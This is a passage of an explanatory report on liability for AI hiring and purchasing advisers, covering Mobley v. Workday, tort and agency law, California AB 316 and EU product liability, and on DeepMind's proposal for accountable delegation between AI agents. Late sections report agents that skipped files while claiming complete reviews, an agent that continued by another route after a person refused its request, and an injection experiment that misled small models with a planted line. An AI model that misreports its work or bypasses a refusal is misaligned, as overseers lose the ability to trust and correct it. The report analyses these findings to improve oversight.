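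Wiles recommends that every AI agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. Thompson's proposal to name overseers before the next failure has the same purpose. The experiment compared labels, so it did not test whether a manager named as the owner of ALEX-3 would catch more of its errors.

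## Mobley v. Workday and liability for advice on whom to give work

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in California, is testing whether a company that sells an AI adviser would have to pay for harm its advice causes to job applicants. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, which includes tools that employers can use to screen applications. By December 2026 the court had ruled several times on who could sue and on what grounds, but no judge or jury had decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

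### What Mobley alleges

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday, and that all of them rejected him. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises his complaint. He alleges that one company rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, and that another, Hewlett Packard, rejected him for a job with much the same requirements as the contract role he already held there.

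Mobley inferred that software was rejecting him and had learned employers' past biases from its training data. His CV named a historically Black college and gave 1995 as his graduation year, which suggested his race and age. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. His main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

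Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false. It said its tools consider only job qualifications and that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes".

### The ruling that Workday could be the employers' agent

Federal discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies. Workday said it was neither and asked the court to dismiss the case. To rule on such a request, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would make a valid claim. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin decided that they would.

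The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Appeals courts in other parts of the country had already held outside companies liable when employers delegated traditional functions to them. In one of those cases, a pension administrator used mortality tables that gave women lower payments than men. Lin reasoned that rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are also traditional functions of an employer, and that the statutes don't treat software differently from a person reading CVs in an office.

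Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor sells employers a tool that it knows, and they don't, will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers did not intend to discriminate, so they are not liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor isn't their agent, the statutes don't cover it, and nobody is liable. Lin called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address".

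The ruling does not make every software company an agent. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would have no part in deciding whom to hire, and neither would an email provider whose service delivered the rejections. Lin distinguished Workday because its tools allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying the employer's criteria "in a rote way".

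She dismissed other parts of the case. She held that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the vacancies himself. He had also not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate, and knowing about a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it.

### A collective action over age

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had only a "low bar" to meet. The decision was preliminary, and its immediate effect was to let the plaintiffs notify other applicants.

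Workday argued that the group of applicants denied a recommendation had no members, because the company does not recommend anyone. But one of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) held that a "low" score could count as a denied recommendation even if a person made the final decision. Judge Lin left the parties to work out whether "fair" or "good" should count too.

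Most other systems that advise on delegation score or rank candidates and leave a person to approve the choice. Under this reasoning, that approval does not automatically protect the company that supplied the ranking.

Workday also objected to the size of the group, saying employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period. Lin replied that an allegation of widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

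### The case in late 2026

The plaintiffs won most of the legal arguments in 2026 but had more trouble getting evidence. In March, Lin ruled that the federal age law protects job applicants as well as employees, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have rejected such claims from applicants. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reported in July that she had refused to let Workday appeal that question before the case ended.

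In June she allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, even for applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that an agent is directly liable under that law for its own conduct. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove first that a particular employer broke the law. This removes one way for a seller and its customers to blame each other.

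In May, the plaintiffs lost an important dispute over access to data from Workday's own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that a magistrate judge ruled the data protected by attorney-client privilege. Privilege is useful here because a company might test less candidly if its opponents could read the results. But it also means the plaintiffs cannot check Workday's public claim that it tests its products rigorously.

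On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject separate class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also argues that each customer decides whether to turn its AI features on, and that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had used a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not.

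The point about the 112 employers matters because software that an employer never turned on can't have caused a rejection there. It is weaker evidence that the features were harmless where employers did use them. Suppose a biased score cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 4 per cent to 3 per cent. Someone who sent 100 applications would expect three interviews instead of four, and would be rejected or ignored nearly every time in either case. Only a comparison of many applicants' scores and ages could reveal the difference, and Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they had obtained did not include it.

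| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can applicants sue the seller as the employers' agent? | Yes, if the tools do what the plaintiffs allege |
| Does the federal age law protect job applicants? | Yes, according to this court |
| Did Workday's AI score the people who joined? | Disputed, with no finding |
| Did it disadvantage older, Black, female or disabled applicants? | Disputed, with no finding |
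| Can the plaintiffs sue as a group? | Only over age so far, and only provisionally; hearing on 9 March 2027 |

### From job applicants to contractors

Lin's ruling depends on statutes that define an employer to include its agents, and those statutes generally protect employees and job applicants, not independent businesses. The ruling may therefore not extend to software that picks a client's contractors, even though an AI adviser may choose a cleaning firm in the same way it chooses a cleaner. In both cases the client has delegated a decision it would normally make, as Workday's customers allegedly did.

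A contractor that loses work because of its owner's race can also sue under the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which covers contracts as well as jobs. But that law requires proof of intentional discrimination, and Lin dismissed Mobley's claim under it because he had not alleged facts that suggested intent. A firm that loses work because a language model recommends a competitor for its familiar name would have an even weaker case, since favouring a well-known company is not usually illegal.

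Lin's distinction between an agent and a spreadsheet is useful outside employment too. In the Albanian clinic example, an official sets the weight on price and the software does the arithmetic, so the software's maker resembles the maker of a spreadsheet. A company that sold a contract-review service using its own criteria would look more like an agent. OpenAI supplied the model that the Department of Veterans Affairs used, but a government engineer wrote the instructions, so OpenAI would probably fall outside the theory.

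The lawsuit also concerns people the software allegedly rejected. Someone injured by a contractor the software recommended would have a different complaint and would have to rely on older, more general rules.

### Who answers for a contractor's mistakes

The Restatements are the usual summary of those rules in the US. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, compiles them from court decisions. The Restatements do not bind courts, but judges often follow them.

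Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a client who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for physical harm that the contractor's carelessness causes to others. The client does not control how the contractor works, and the contractor can insure against accidents and include the cost in its price. But the rule has so many exceptions that the commentary describes it as general only where there is no good reason to depart from it.

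One exception is careless selection. A client must take reasonable care to choose a competent contractor for work that is dangerous if done badly, and greater danger calls for more care. The client is liable only if the harm was caused by the same fault that made the contractor a poor choice. For example, a client who hires an unskilled electrician may be liable for a fire caused by bad wiring, but probably not for one the electrician started by dropping a cigarette.

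There is no settled rule on whether asking an AI system counts as reasonable care. If a system had a good record of choosing competent firms, relying on it might be more careful than asking one of the manager's friends. But if a contractor's work could kill someone and its licence can be checked on a public website, a court would probably expect the client to check it.

Another exception covers duties that the client can't delegate. If a statute requires a building's owner to take certain safety precautions, the owner can pay a contractor to take them. But if the contractor fails to do so, the owner is still liable to the people the statute protects, even if the owner chose the contractor carefully. EU financial law puts banks in a similar position towards their supervisors.

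The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) deals with delegation chains. An agent with authority to do so may appoint a subagent, and then answers to the original client for what the subagent does. A purchasing consultant who hires a second consultant to check references therefore cannot tell the client to take its complaint elsewhere. The Restatement treats a computer program differently: it cannot be an agent in this legal sense and is a tool of whoever uses it. When an AI orchestrator passes work to another model, a court would look for the companies or people behind each of them. (Those companies can also divide the liability by contract, an idea that Google DeepMind researchers have developed.)

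### Liability for careless advice

An adviser can be liable without being anyone's agent. Under the Restatement of Torts, a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business dealings may have to compensate them for financial losses they suffer by justifiably relying on it. The adviser is liable only to a limited group whom it meant to guide or knew its customer would pass the information to. This rule would do little for the nine employees in the payroll example, who never saw the recommendation. The manager would struggle to identify a false statement in it.

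A separate rule for physical harm, including property damage, protects more people. Someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable to third parties if acting on that information foreseeably puts them in danger, even if they never heard the advice.

California's Supreme Court applied this rule to advice on whom to hire in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997). According to the lawsuit, several school districts had written glowing references for an administrator without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct against him. Another district hired him, and a 13-year-old student there alleged that he assaulted her. The court allowed her to sue the districts that wrote the references, although neither she nor her family had read them.

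The decision is perhaps the closest human precedent for an AI that recommends a dangerous contractor. But the districts allegedly knew about the complaints and gave unreserved praise anyway, while the seller of an AI adviser may know nothing about the firm its software recommends. In that case, the claimant would have to show that the seller was careless in how it built, tested or described the system.

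### The defence that California removed

California no longer lets a software company defend itself by arguing that its AI, rather than anyone at the company, chose the contractor. The law, AB 316, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Under the operative text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

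*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), an announcement from the office of the law's sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, refers to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm. Purchasing was not her main concern, but the law's wording is broad enough to cover an AI system that advises on delegating work.

Under AB 316, a claimant still has to prove a case under existing law. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) cites, for example, the general duty to use ordinary care in managing one's property. Defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

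These exceptions leave much of the problem Matthias described with his self-adjusting lift unsolved. The manufacturer could no longer argue in a Californian court that the lift had acted on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have predicted what the lift would learn. The law also does little to weaken Workday's main defence, which rests on its customers' decisions rather than the autonomy of its software.

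### Software as a product in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further. It expressly treats software as a product and makes software makers liable without proof of carelessness. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Courts may presume either if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

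The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the directive's starting date from "after 9 December 2026" to "after 8 December 2026", so the rules also cover products first sold or put into use on 9 December. Older products remain under the previous directive, from 1985, unless someone later modifies them substantially.

The new directive excludes many of the losses that delegation advice is likely to cause. It covers death, injury, damage to property and some loss of private data, but only for natural persons, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* notes. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the nine employees could not use it to recover their missing pay. It also does not cover discrimination by itself, which would rule out a claim like Mobley's. Property used only for work is excluded too, though Cuatrecasas' *New directive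 on liability for defective products* (2024) notes that property used both privately and professionally is covered.

It is less clear whether bad advice makes software defective. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar result in 2021, when it held that incorrect advice in a health column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column told readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction.

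A US appeals court had similarly refused in 1991 to hold a publisher liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on its mushroom encyclopedia. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to work as intended might also be treated as a product.

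An AI adviser has features of both. Its answer is text, like the encyclopedia, but a customer may buy it to perform a task, such as checking contractors' licences. If it reports a suspended licence as valid, the argument that it malfunctioned seems stronger than the argument that it published a mistake. A general chatbot's opinion that a firm "seems reliable" would be closer to the newspaper column. Courts have not yet settled where to draw the line.

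In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of what the first directive leaves out. The proposal concerned fault-based claims under national law, which in some countries include claims for financial loss and discrimination. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so each country's own rules still govern those claims.

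### A fire next door

In a hypothetical case, a furniture wholesaler in California asks an AI purchasing adviser to find a firm to maintain its warehouse sprinklers. A software company sells the adviser, which runs on another company's language model. The adviser recommends the cheapest of three quotes, $3,900 a year against $7,200 and $7,800, and describes the firm as licensed. But the state suspended the firm's licence eight months ago because it had left water valves shut after tests. The wholesaler's manager signs without checking.

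A technician tests a warehouse's sprinklers and leaves the main valve closed. Two months later a battery charger catches fire, no water comes out, and the fire destroys the warehouse and the building next door, where a baker lives above the shop. The baker loses $700,000 and could sue four parties.

| Defendant | The baker's claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler (client) | It chose the firm carelessly, and the law required it to keep the sprinklers working | It will say that it reasonably trusted the adviser, and that the sprinkler rules protect people in the warehouse, not neighbours |
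| The maintenance firm (contractor) | Its technician left the valve shut | The baker was not its customer, and it may be unable to pay |
| The software maker | It carelessly told the client that the firm was licensed | The client could have checked the licence, so its reliance may not have been reasonable |
| The model maker | Its model states unverified facts with confidence | It did not choose this use and may not have foreseen the danger |

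The claim against the maintenance firm is the most straightforward, because its technician shut a valve that had been open and so made the fire more dangerous. In a 1928 New York case, a warehouse owner failed to recover from a water company whose hydrants had too little pressure to fight a fire, but that company had only failed to help.

The case against the wholesaler is also fairly strong. The suspension was public, sprinkler maintenance is plainly a matter of safety, and the firm lost its licence over the same fault that caused the damage. If the state had suspended the licence over an unpaid fee, careless selection would be much harder to prove. The wholesaler could also be liable without any carelessness if the fire code gives it a duty that is meant to protect neighbours and can't be delegated.

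The baker could rely on the rule behind *Randi W.* against the software maker. AB 316 would prevent the maker from arguing that the AI had picked the firm by itself. The maker could still argue that it told customers to check licences, which the wholesaler failed to do. The strength of that argument would depend on how the maker sold the product. A warning in the small print would not help much if the maker had advertised "fully vetted contractors".

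The model maker could argue that the software company is responsible, because it chose the model for this purpose and could have connected it to the state's licence database. The baker would have a stronger case with evidence that the model maker knew its model often invented licence details and marketed it for vetting contractors anyway.

### Contracts that cap what the makers pay

Contracts may affect who finally bears the loss as much as the rules on fault do. Business software contracts commonly limit the seller's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Many also exclude indirect losses and require the customer to reimburse the seller if outsiders sue over how the customer used the product.

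Suppose a court puts 60 per cent of the fault on the maintenance firm, 25 per cent on the wholesaler and 15 per cent on the software maker. The maintenance firm can pay only $100,000. California lets a victim collect all of a financial loss from any defendant at fault, so the baker collects the other $600,000 from the wholesaler. The wholesaler then asks the software maker for its share, but their contract caps all claims at $9,000, one year's fees.

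| Party | Share of the fault | Share of the loss | Pays in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance firm | 60% | $420,000 | $100,000 |
| Wholesaler | 25% | $175,000 | $591,000 |
| Software maker | 15% | $105,000 | $9,000 |

The wholesaler, or its insurer, bears 84 per cent of the loss, though the wholesaler was only 25 per cent at fault. Most of the difference arises because the maintenance firm cannot pay, but the cap adds $96,000. The wholesaler had real control over the choice, so this is not quite an accountability gap. But it leaves the software maker with little financial reason to improve its licence checks.

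The baker never agreed to the cap and could sue the software maker directly for more than $9,000. But if the contract makes the wholesaler reimburse the software maker for such claims, the wholesaler may end up paying that money too. A similar cap in the contract between the software maker and the model maker would limit what the model maker has to contribute.

Customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. A wholesaler that plans to use an adviser for safety work could ask for a higher cap on losses from false statements about licences or insurance, and for proof that the seller has its own insurance. Small customers usually have to accept the standard contract. Courts set some limits. California courts, for example, will not enforce a cap on liability for deliberate harm.

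If the same fire happened in Rotterdam, and the software had gone on sale after 8 December 2026, the baker could also bring a claim under the EU directive. The baker would not have to prove that the software maker was careless, and the maker could not rely on a contractual cap to limit the claim. But the baker would still have to persuade a court that a false statement about a licence was a defect in the software, and that this defect, not just the closed valve, caused the fire damage. The directive would cover the flat and its furniture but not the ovens, which the baker used only for work.

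## Google DeepMind's proposal for accountable delegation between agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a February 2026 paper by Tomašev and two colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes terms that the companies behind a chain of AI agents could use to agree in advance who pays if the chain fails. It also proposes ways for agents to check and limit the work they hand over. The paper draws on research on human organisations and on computer security. It contains no experiment, so most of the evidence on whether its mechanisms would work comes from other researchers' studies of similar mechanisms.

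### Why delegating is more than splitting a task

Suppose an office's AI assistant asks a payroll agent for this month's pay, and the payroll agent asks another agent to multiply everyone's hours by their base rate. Each agent follows its instructions, but the result leaves out the night-shift supplement. The agents have split the task without any of them taking responsibility for paying people correctly.

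Tomašev and colleagues count a handover as delegation only if authority, responsibility and accountability move with the work, and both sides know the limits of their roles. An agent needs some authority, such as access to bank details, to do anything useful, and it can use that authority to cause harm that nobody's instructions mentioned. In human organisations, people who receive authority usually have to answer for how they use it. If AI agents pass on only the authority, it becomes hard to tell afterwards who was at fault.

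The researchers also worry that agents will obey too readily. Management theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that employees carry out without thinking about them. A language model's zone is wide because it generally complies unless a request triggers its safety training, so a slightly wrong instruction can pass unquestioned through every agent in a long chain. The researchers want agents to recognise ambiguous requests and then challenge the delegator or ask a person. A payroll agent that had accepted responsibility for correct pay would have a reason to ask whether the office owed anyone more than base pay.

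### Splitting work until someone can check it

A delegator first weighs the task. The paper lists eleven characteristics, and the most important for accountability are probably criticality (how much harm a failure would do), reversibility and verifiability. In the payroll office, they might apply like this:

| Task | Harm if it fails | Can anyone undo it? | Can anyone check it? | Sensible handling |
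|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformat the timesheets | Small | Yes | Easily | Hand it over without formalities |
| Calculate the pay | Large | Yes, until payday | Yes, against old payslips | Hand it over and check before paying |
| Send the payments | Large | With difficulty | Only afterwards | Ask a person to confirm |
| Choose a new provider | Large | Slowly | Not as a single task | Split it further |

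The last row calls for "contract-first decomposition", the researchers' term for handing over part of a task only if there is a precise way to verify the result. If there isn't, the delegator splits the part again until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated test. "Choose a provider" might become four questions: which providers hold a licence, which serve the area, what each charges, and whether each handles night shifts.

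Somebody still has to choose between a cheap provider and a helpful one, and no test can settle that choice. In *How agents can delegate better*, Tomasev and Yadav (2026) accept that some parts of a task will need subjective judgement, and suggest that identifying those parts shows where to spend people's time. Their article is guidance for Google Cloud customers, and Tomasev also led the DeepMind paper.

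Splitting a job into pieces that can each be checked has a weakness that the proposal doesn't discuss. Every piece can pass its check while the whole job fails, because a piece left off the list is never checked. For example, an agent could correctly verify base pay and overtime for nine employees who are still underpaid because the list omitted another part of their pay. Splitting the work makes checking easier, but it also makes the result depend more on whether the list is complete.

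### Choosing a delegate and limiting its access

Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central registries of agents would scale, so they propose markets in which delegators advertise tasks and agents or people bid. A bid would include a price, a completion time, a privacy guarantee and a bond, which is money the bidder can lose if it performs badly. The delegator would say in advance what evidence it will accept as proof of completion, and an agent that couldn't supply it would have to decline the task. The contract would also protect the delegate, for example by compensating it if the task is cancelled.

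The delegator would judge bidders by their signed credentials in particular skills. A single reputation score is easier to manipulate, since an agent could raise it by accepting only easy jobs.

Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, tested a similar idea independently. He simulated ten delegates, three of which exaggerated their quality. Always choosing the delegate with the highest self-reported score gave an average quality of 0.55 out of 1, worse than the 0.68 from choosing at random. Choosing by verified quality gave 0.95. But the simulation used each delegate's true quality as its verified score, so the result shows the value of perfect credentials. Self-reports also did worse than random choice in only 10 of 36 variations, mostly those with many exaggerators. In a small trial with real Claude models, verified scores did no better than random choice.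 (Measured success rates did improve the choices of the orchestrators in DecisionBench, though many were still poor.)

The chosen delegate would then receive only the access its part of the work requires. The researchers suggest digital tokens with conditions attached, such as one that only allows an agent to read a single project folder. When B passes part of its work to C, it can add conditions to the token but can't remove any. If an attacker takes control of C, the damage is limited to that folder. For riskier work, the access would expire with the task, and a sudden fall in an agent's reputation would cancel its tokens all along the chain.

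*PCM* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages between agents, applies the same principle to authority in general. Every chain of permissions starts with a named person who approved the exact terms, so an investigator would at least have someone to start with. Each later link in the chain can only narrow those terms.

### Signed reports on the next agent

If agent A hires agent B and B passes part of the work to agent C, A often can't monitor C, because A and C have no contract and B may not want A to know who C is. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that B check C's work and send A an attestation, a signed statement such as "Sub-task 2 completed", with a quality score and the computing time used.

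A then monitors B's ability to monitor C. When B delivers the finished work, A checks B's own part and uses B's attestation to check that B properly verified C's part. If C used a fourth agent, C would attest to that agent's work in the same way. An outside body would certify B's checking methods to give A some reason to believe B's reports.

EU financial law also leaves much of this monitoring to a bank's suppliers, but the bank keeps its own rights of access to important subcontractors, so it does not rely entirely on what suppliers report.

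### The liability rule and the firebreak

Under the proposal, each agent is responsible for all the work it accepts, including any parts it delegates. For example, A might delegate a task to B, which delegates part of it to C. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims from B under their contract, and B claims from C under theirs. B can't redirect A's claim to C. The American rule on subagents works in much the same way for people and companies.

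In *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026), other researchers propose dividing responsibility so that each agent's share equals the part of the decision it kept. If A hands 80 per cent of a decision to B, and B passes three-quarters of that to C, then A has 20 per cent of the responsibility, B 20 per cent and C 60 per cent. These shares may describe the causes of a failure more fairly, but they are a worse basis for compensating A. If C can't pay, A can't recover C's 60 per cent of the loss, whereas under DeepMind's rule B would owe A for that part as well.

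*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between agents, notes that A2A, a widely known protocol agents use to find and instruct one another, has no settled answer to who bears the consequences when a task fails after several handovers. RAILS would record on each agent's permanent file how well it chose its delegates, as well as how well it did its own work.

Even with a clear rule, the person at the start of a long chain cannot reasonably audit the sixth agent. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose a "liability firebreak", named after the strip of cleared land that stops a forest fire. The contract sets a point at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human for renewed authority.

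Firebreaks are meant to keep responsibility from weakening unnoticed as the delegation chain grows. The paper covers them in only a few lines. It calls for stricter firebreaks where a task can't be undone, but it doesn't specify how many handovers should trigger one or how an agent would show that it could pay.

### A $100,000 shipment and a $20,000 bond

In an invented example, a clinic's purchasing agent, A, asks a logistics agent, B, to deliver $100,000 worth of vaccine. B plans the route and asks a third agent, C, to book a refrigerated lorry. A's instructions, B's plan and C's booking are each right 95 per cent of the time, and an error in any of them ruins the vaccine. If the errors are independent, all three steps succeed 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7 per cent of the time, so about one shipment in seven fails even though each agent is fairly reliable. With ten such steps, the success rate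 would be about 60 per cent.

B has posted a $20,000 bond, which pays out if B or C makes a mistake.

| What happens | Chance | Loss | Paid from the bond | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three steps succeed | 85.7% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| B or C makes a mistake | 9.8% | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Only A makes a mistake | 4.5% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

The uncovered loss averages about $12,300 per shipment. B is legally liable for the remaining $80,000 when B or C is at fault, but the clinic will get that money only if B's owner has it.

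A small bond also gives B too little reason to be careful. Suppose an extra check costs $1,500 per shipment and makes a mistake by B or C two percentage points less likely. On average, the check would prevent about $1,900 of losses, so it is worth doing. But it would save B only $400 of its bond, so an owner with nothing else to lose would skip it.

A firebreak at B would make B either accept liability for the whole $100,000 or stop and ask the clinic. B's acceptance would do little for the clinic if B's owner has only $20,000. The clinic's manager might then feel safer without being better protected. The firebreak would work much better if B first had to prove it was insured.

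Tomašev and colleagues' procedure for disputes creates another difficulty. The work counts as successful unless the delegator objects within a set period, and an objector has to put up a bond as large as the one posted by the agent doing the work. The clinic would need $20,000 in cash to challenge B, which should deter frivolous complaints but also some honest ones. If a nurse discovers after the deadline that the vaccine got warm, B keeps its bond and loses only reputation.

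### Someone has to stand behind the agent

The paper often describes agents as if they could owe money. An AI agent owns nothing, so "B is liable" must mean that a person or company behind B is liable. *AI agent agency* warns that legal language can mislead consumers into assuming that an AI agent owes them the loyalty and care that a human agent would.

Under the proposal, every agent would have a verifiable identity and sign its messages, and insurers would cover people for damage that other safeguards failed to prevent. The proposal does not require, as it should, that each agent have a named owner with enough money to cover the damage it causes. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) would add the name through a credential that binds each agent to the human responsible for it. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would divide liability among the agent's provider, the platform it works on and the account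 holder who authorised it, and suggests that high-risk providers carry insurance or post a bond before they are certified.

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Trust* that users of most current agents pay in advance and bear any remaining risk themselves. Under their proposed payment scheme, a third party holds the agent's fee until the work passes inspection. If the agent has to handle the user's money, an underwriter can promise to cover losses in return for a premium, and can require a deposit from the agent's provider.

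They simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15 per cent, close to that of the vaccine shipments. When the underwriter charged just enough to cover its expected losses, users' losses fell by 61 per cent, but a few large claims left the underwriter insolvent. It stayed solvent with a 10 per cent surcharge. When the premium doubled, users bought cover for 13 per cent of jobs, down from 45 per cent, and their losses fell by only 24 per cent.

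Hua and colleagues did not base these figures on real failure rates, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't predict its size. For the vaccine, an insurer that covered everything the bond left out would have to charge more than $12,300 per shipment to make a profit. At that price the clinic would probably do better to use a shorter chain.

### When approvals become routine

The firebreak's other option is to ask the human, which works only if the human reads the request. The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose users can approve or reject its actions one at a time. They approve 97 per cent of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence that users aren't reading them. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6 per cent rejected a clearly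 dangerous command that had replaced one of the normal requests. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it was announcing the check as its product's new default. Testers may also take less care in a test environment than with their own files. Others have noticed the same problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue more than growing trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity, another AI company, regards approval fatigue as a core weakness.

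Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many approval requests will start approving them without thought, and that the person overseeing a delegation chain may end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over. They propose letting low-risk work run without interruption and demanding more effort from the person when the stakes or the uncertainty rise, for example by requiring a written justification.

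Anthropic's figures offer some support for asking people to make fewer, larger decisions. Users reject only 3 per cent of single actions but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposes. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, but people evidently do read plans. A firebreak that asked the clinic's manager to approve a delivery plan, including the companies' names and the uncovered $80,000, would be more likely to work than one that asked about each booking.

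The agent also has to stop when a person refuses its request. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. A careless approval, meanwhile, still counts against the person who gave it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system for controlling agents that records every approval under the approver's name, but acknowledges that the system cannot prevent people from approving requests without evaluating them. Such a log would make it easy to blame the clinic's manager, whether or not the manager had time to read the requests.

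### What a signature proves

An attestation can be authentic but wrong. If C gets 50 of 1,000 bookings wrong and B's checks catch 60 per cent of the errors, B will sign for 20 bad bookings, and A will find a valid signature on each of them.

Agents' reports on their own checking are a poor basis for attestations. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped some of the files they were assigned to review in 68 per cent of runs. In 80 per cent of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. A signed report would have been false or misleading in more than half of all runs. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-examined ten fixes that agents in a working system had declared successful, and 40 per cent of the code-level claims failed. The sample is tiny, but the paper also describes how such errors spread, because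 an agent that believes a safeguard is in place may drop its own precautions.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of signatures in *Signed but Not Safe*. One agent read a user's request and listed its requirements, software signed the list, and other agents made the decision. Ordinary code then checked the decision against the list. These signatures protected instructions going down a chain of agents, whereas attestations send reports up it, but the same limit should apply to both.

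When an attacker altered the list on its way down the chain, the signed version never led to a decision that broke a requirement. Unsigned lists did so 79 percentage points more often. The researchers then planted one misleading line before the list was signed:

| Model | Bad decisions without the line | Bad decisions with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
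| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

Every bad decision under this attack came from a list that was already wrong when the software signed it, so signing it preserved the error. These are small models, and stronger ones might be harder to mislead. An added filter stopped all of these attacks, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had built its word lists from the same attack templates. It also refused 11 to 46 per cent of legitimate requests.

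With Qwen3-8B, the code check caught 78.7 per cent of the bad decisions and an AI checker caught 59.0 per cent. This supports the DeepMind researchers' preference for splitting work until a formal test applies, since an attestation backed by a formal test is worth more than one backed by another model's opinion.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that checks can fail. Besides certifying the checker, they rely on dispute panels and on lasting damage to the reputation of an agent that signs for bad work, both of which come after the harm. *PCM* would make false reports harder to write by requiring a message to carry records from a log that the sending agent can't edit. For the clinic, that could mean attaching the lorry's temperature readings to B's report. The thermometer could still be faulty, but B could no longer just assert that the vaccine stayed cold.

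### Who can afford the checks

Thorough checking takes time and money, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury good, with poorer users left to rely on unchecked agents. Competition could make this worse, because an agent that skips checks can charge less. The researchers propose a minimum level of reliability for every user, and compulsory checks for certain kinds of work, such as payments and health data. They leave enforcement to unspecified "governance layers".

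The amount of computation that verification takes depends on what needs checking. Google DeepMind recommends zero-knowledge proofs, among other techniques, which let an agent prove a statement about confidential data without revealing the data. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system in which one agent proves to another that a client's order is below a limit, without disclosing the amount. The proof took 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 to verify on an ordinary processor, so computing time is little reason to omit this kind of check.

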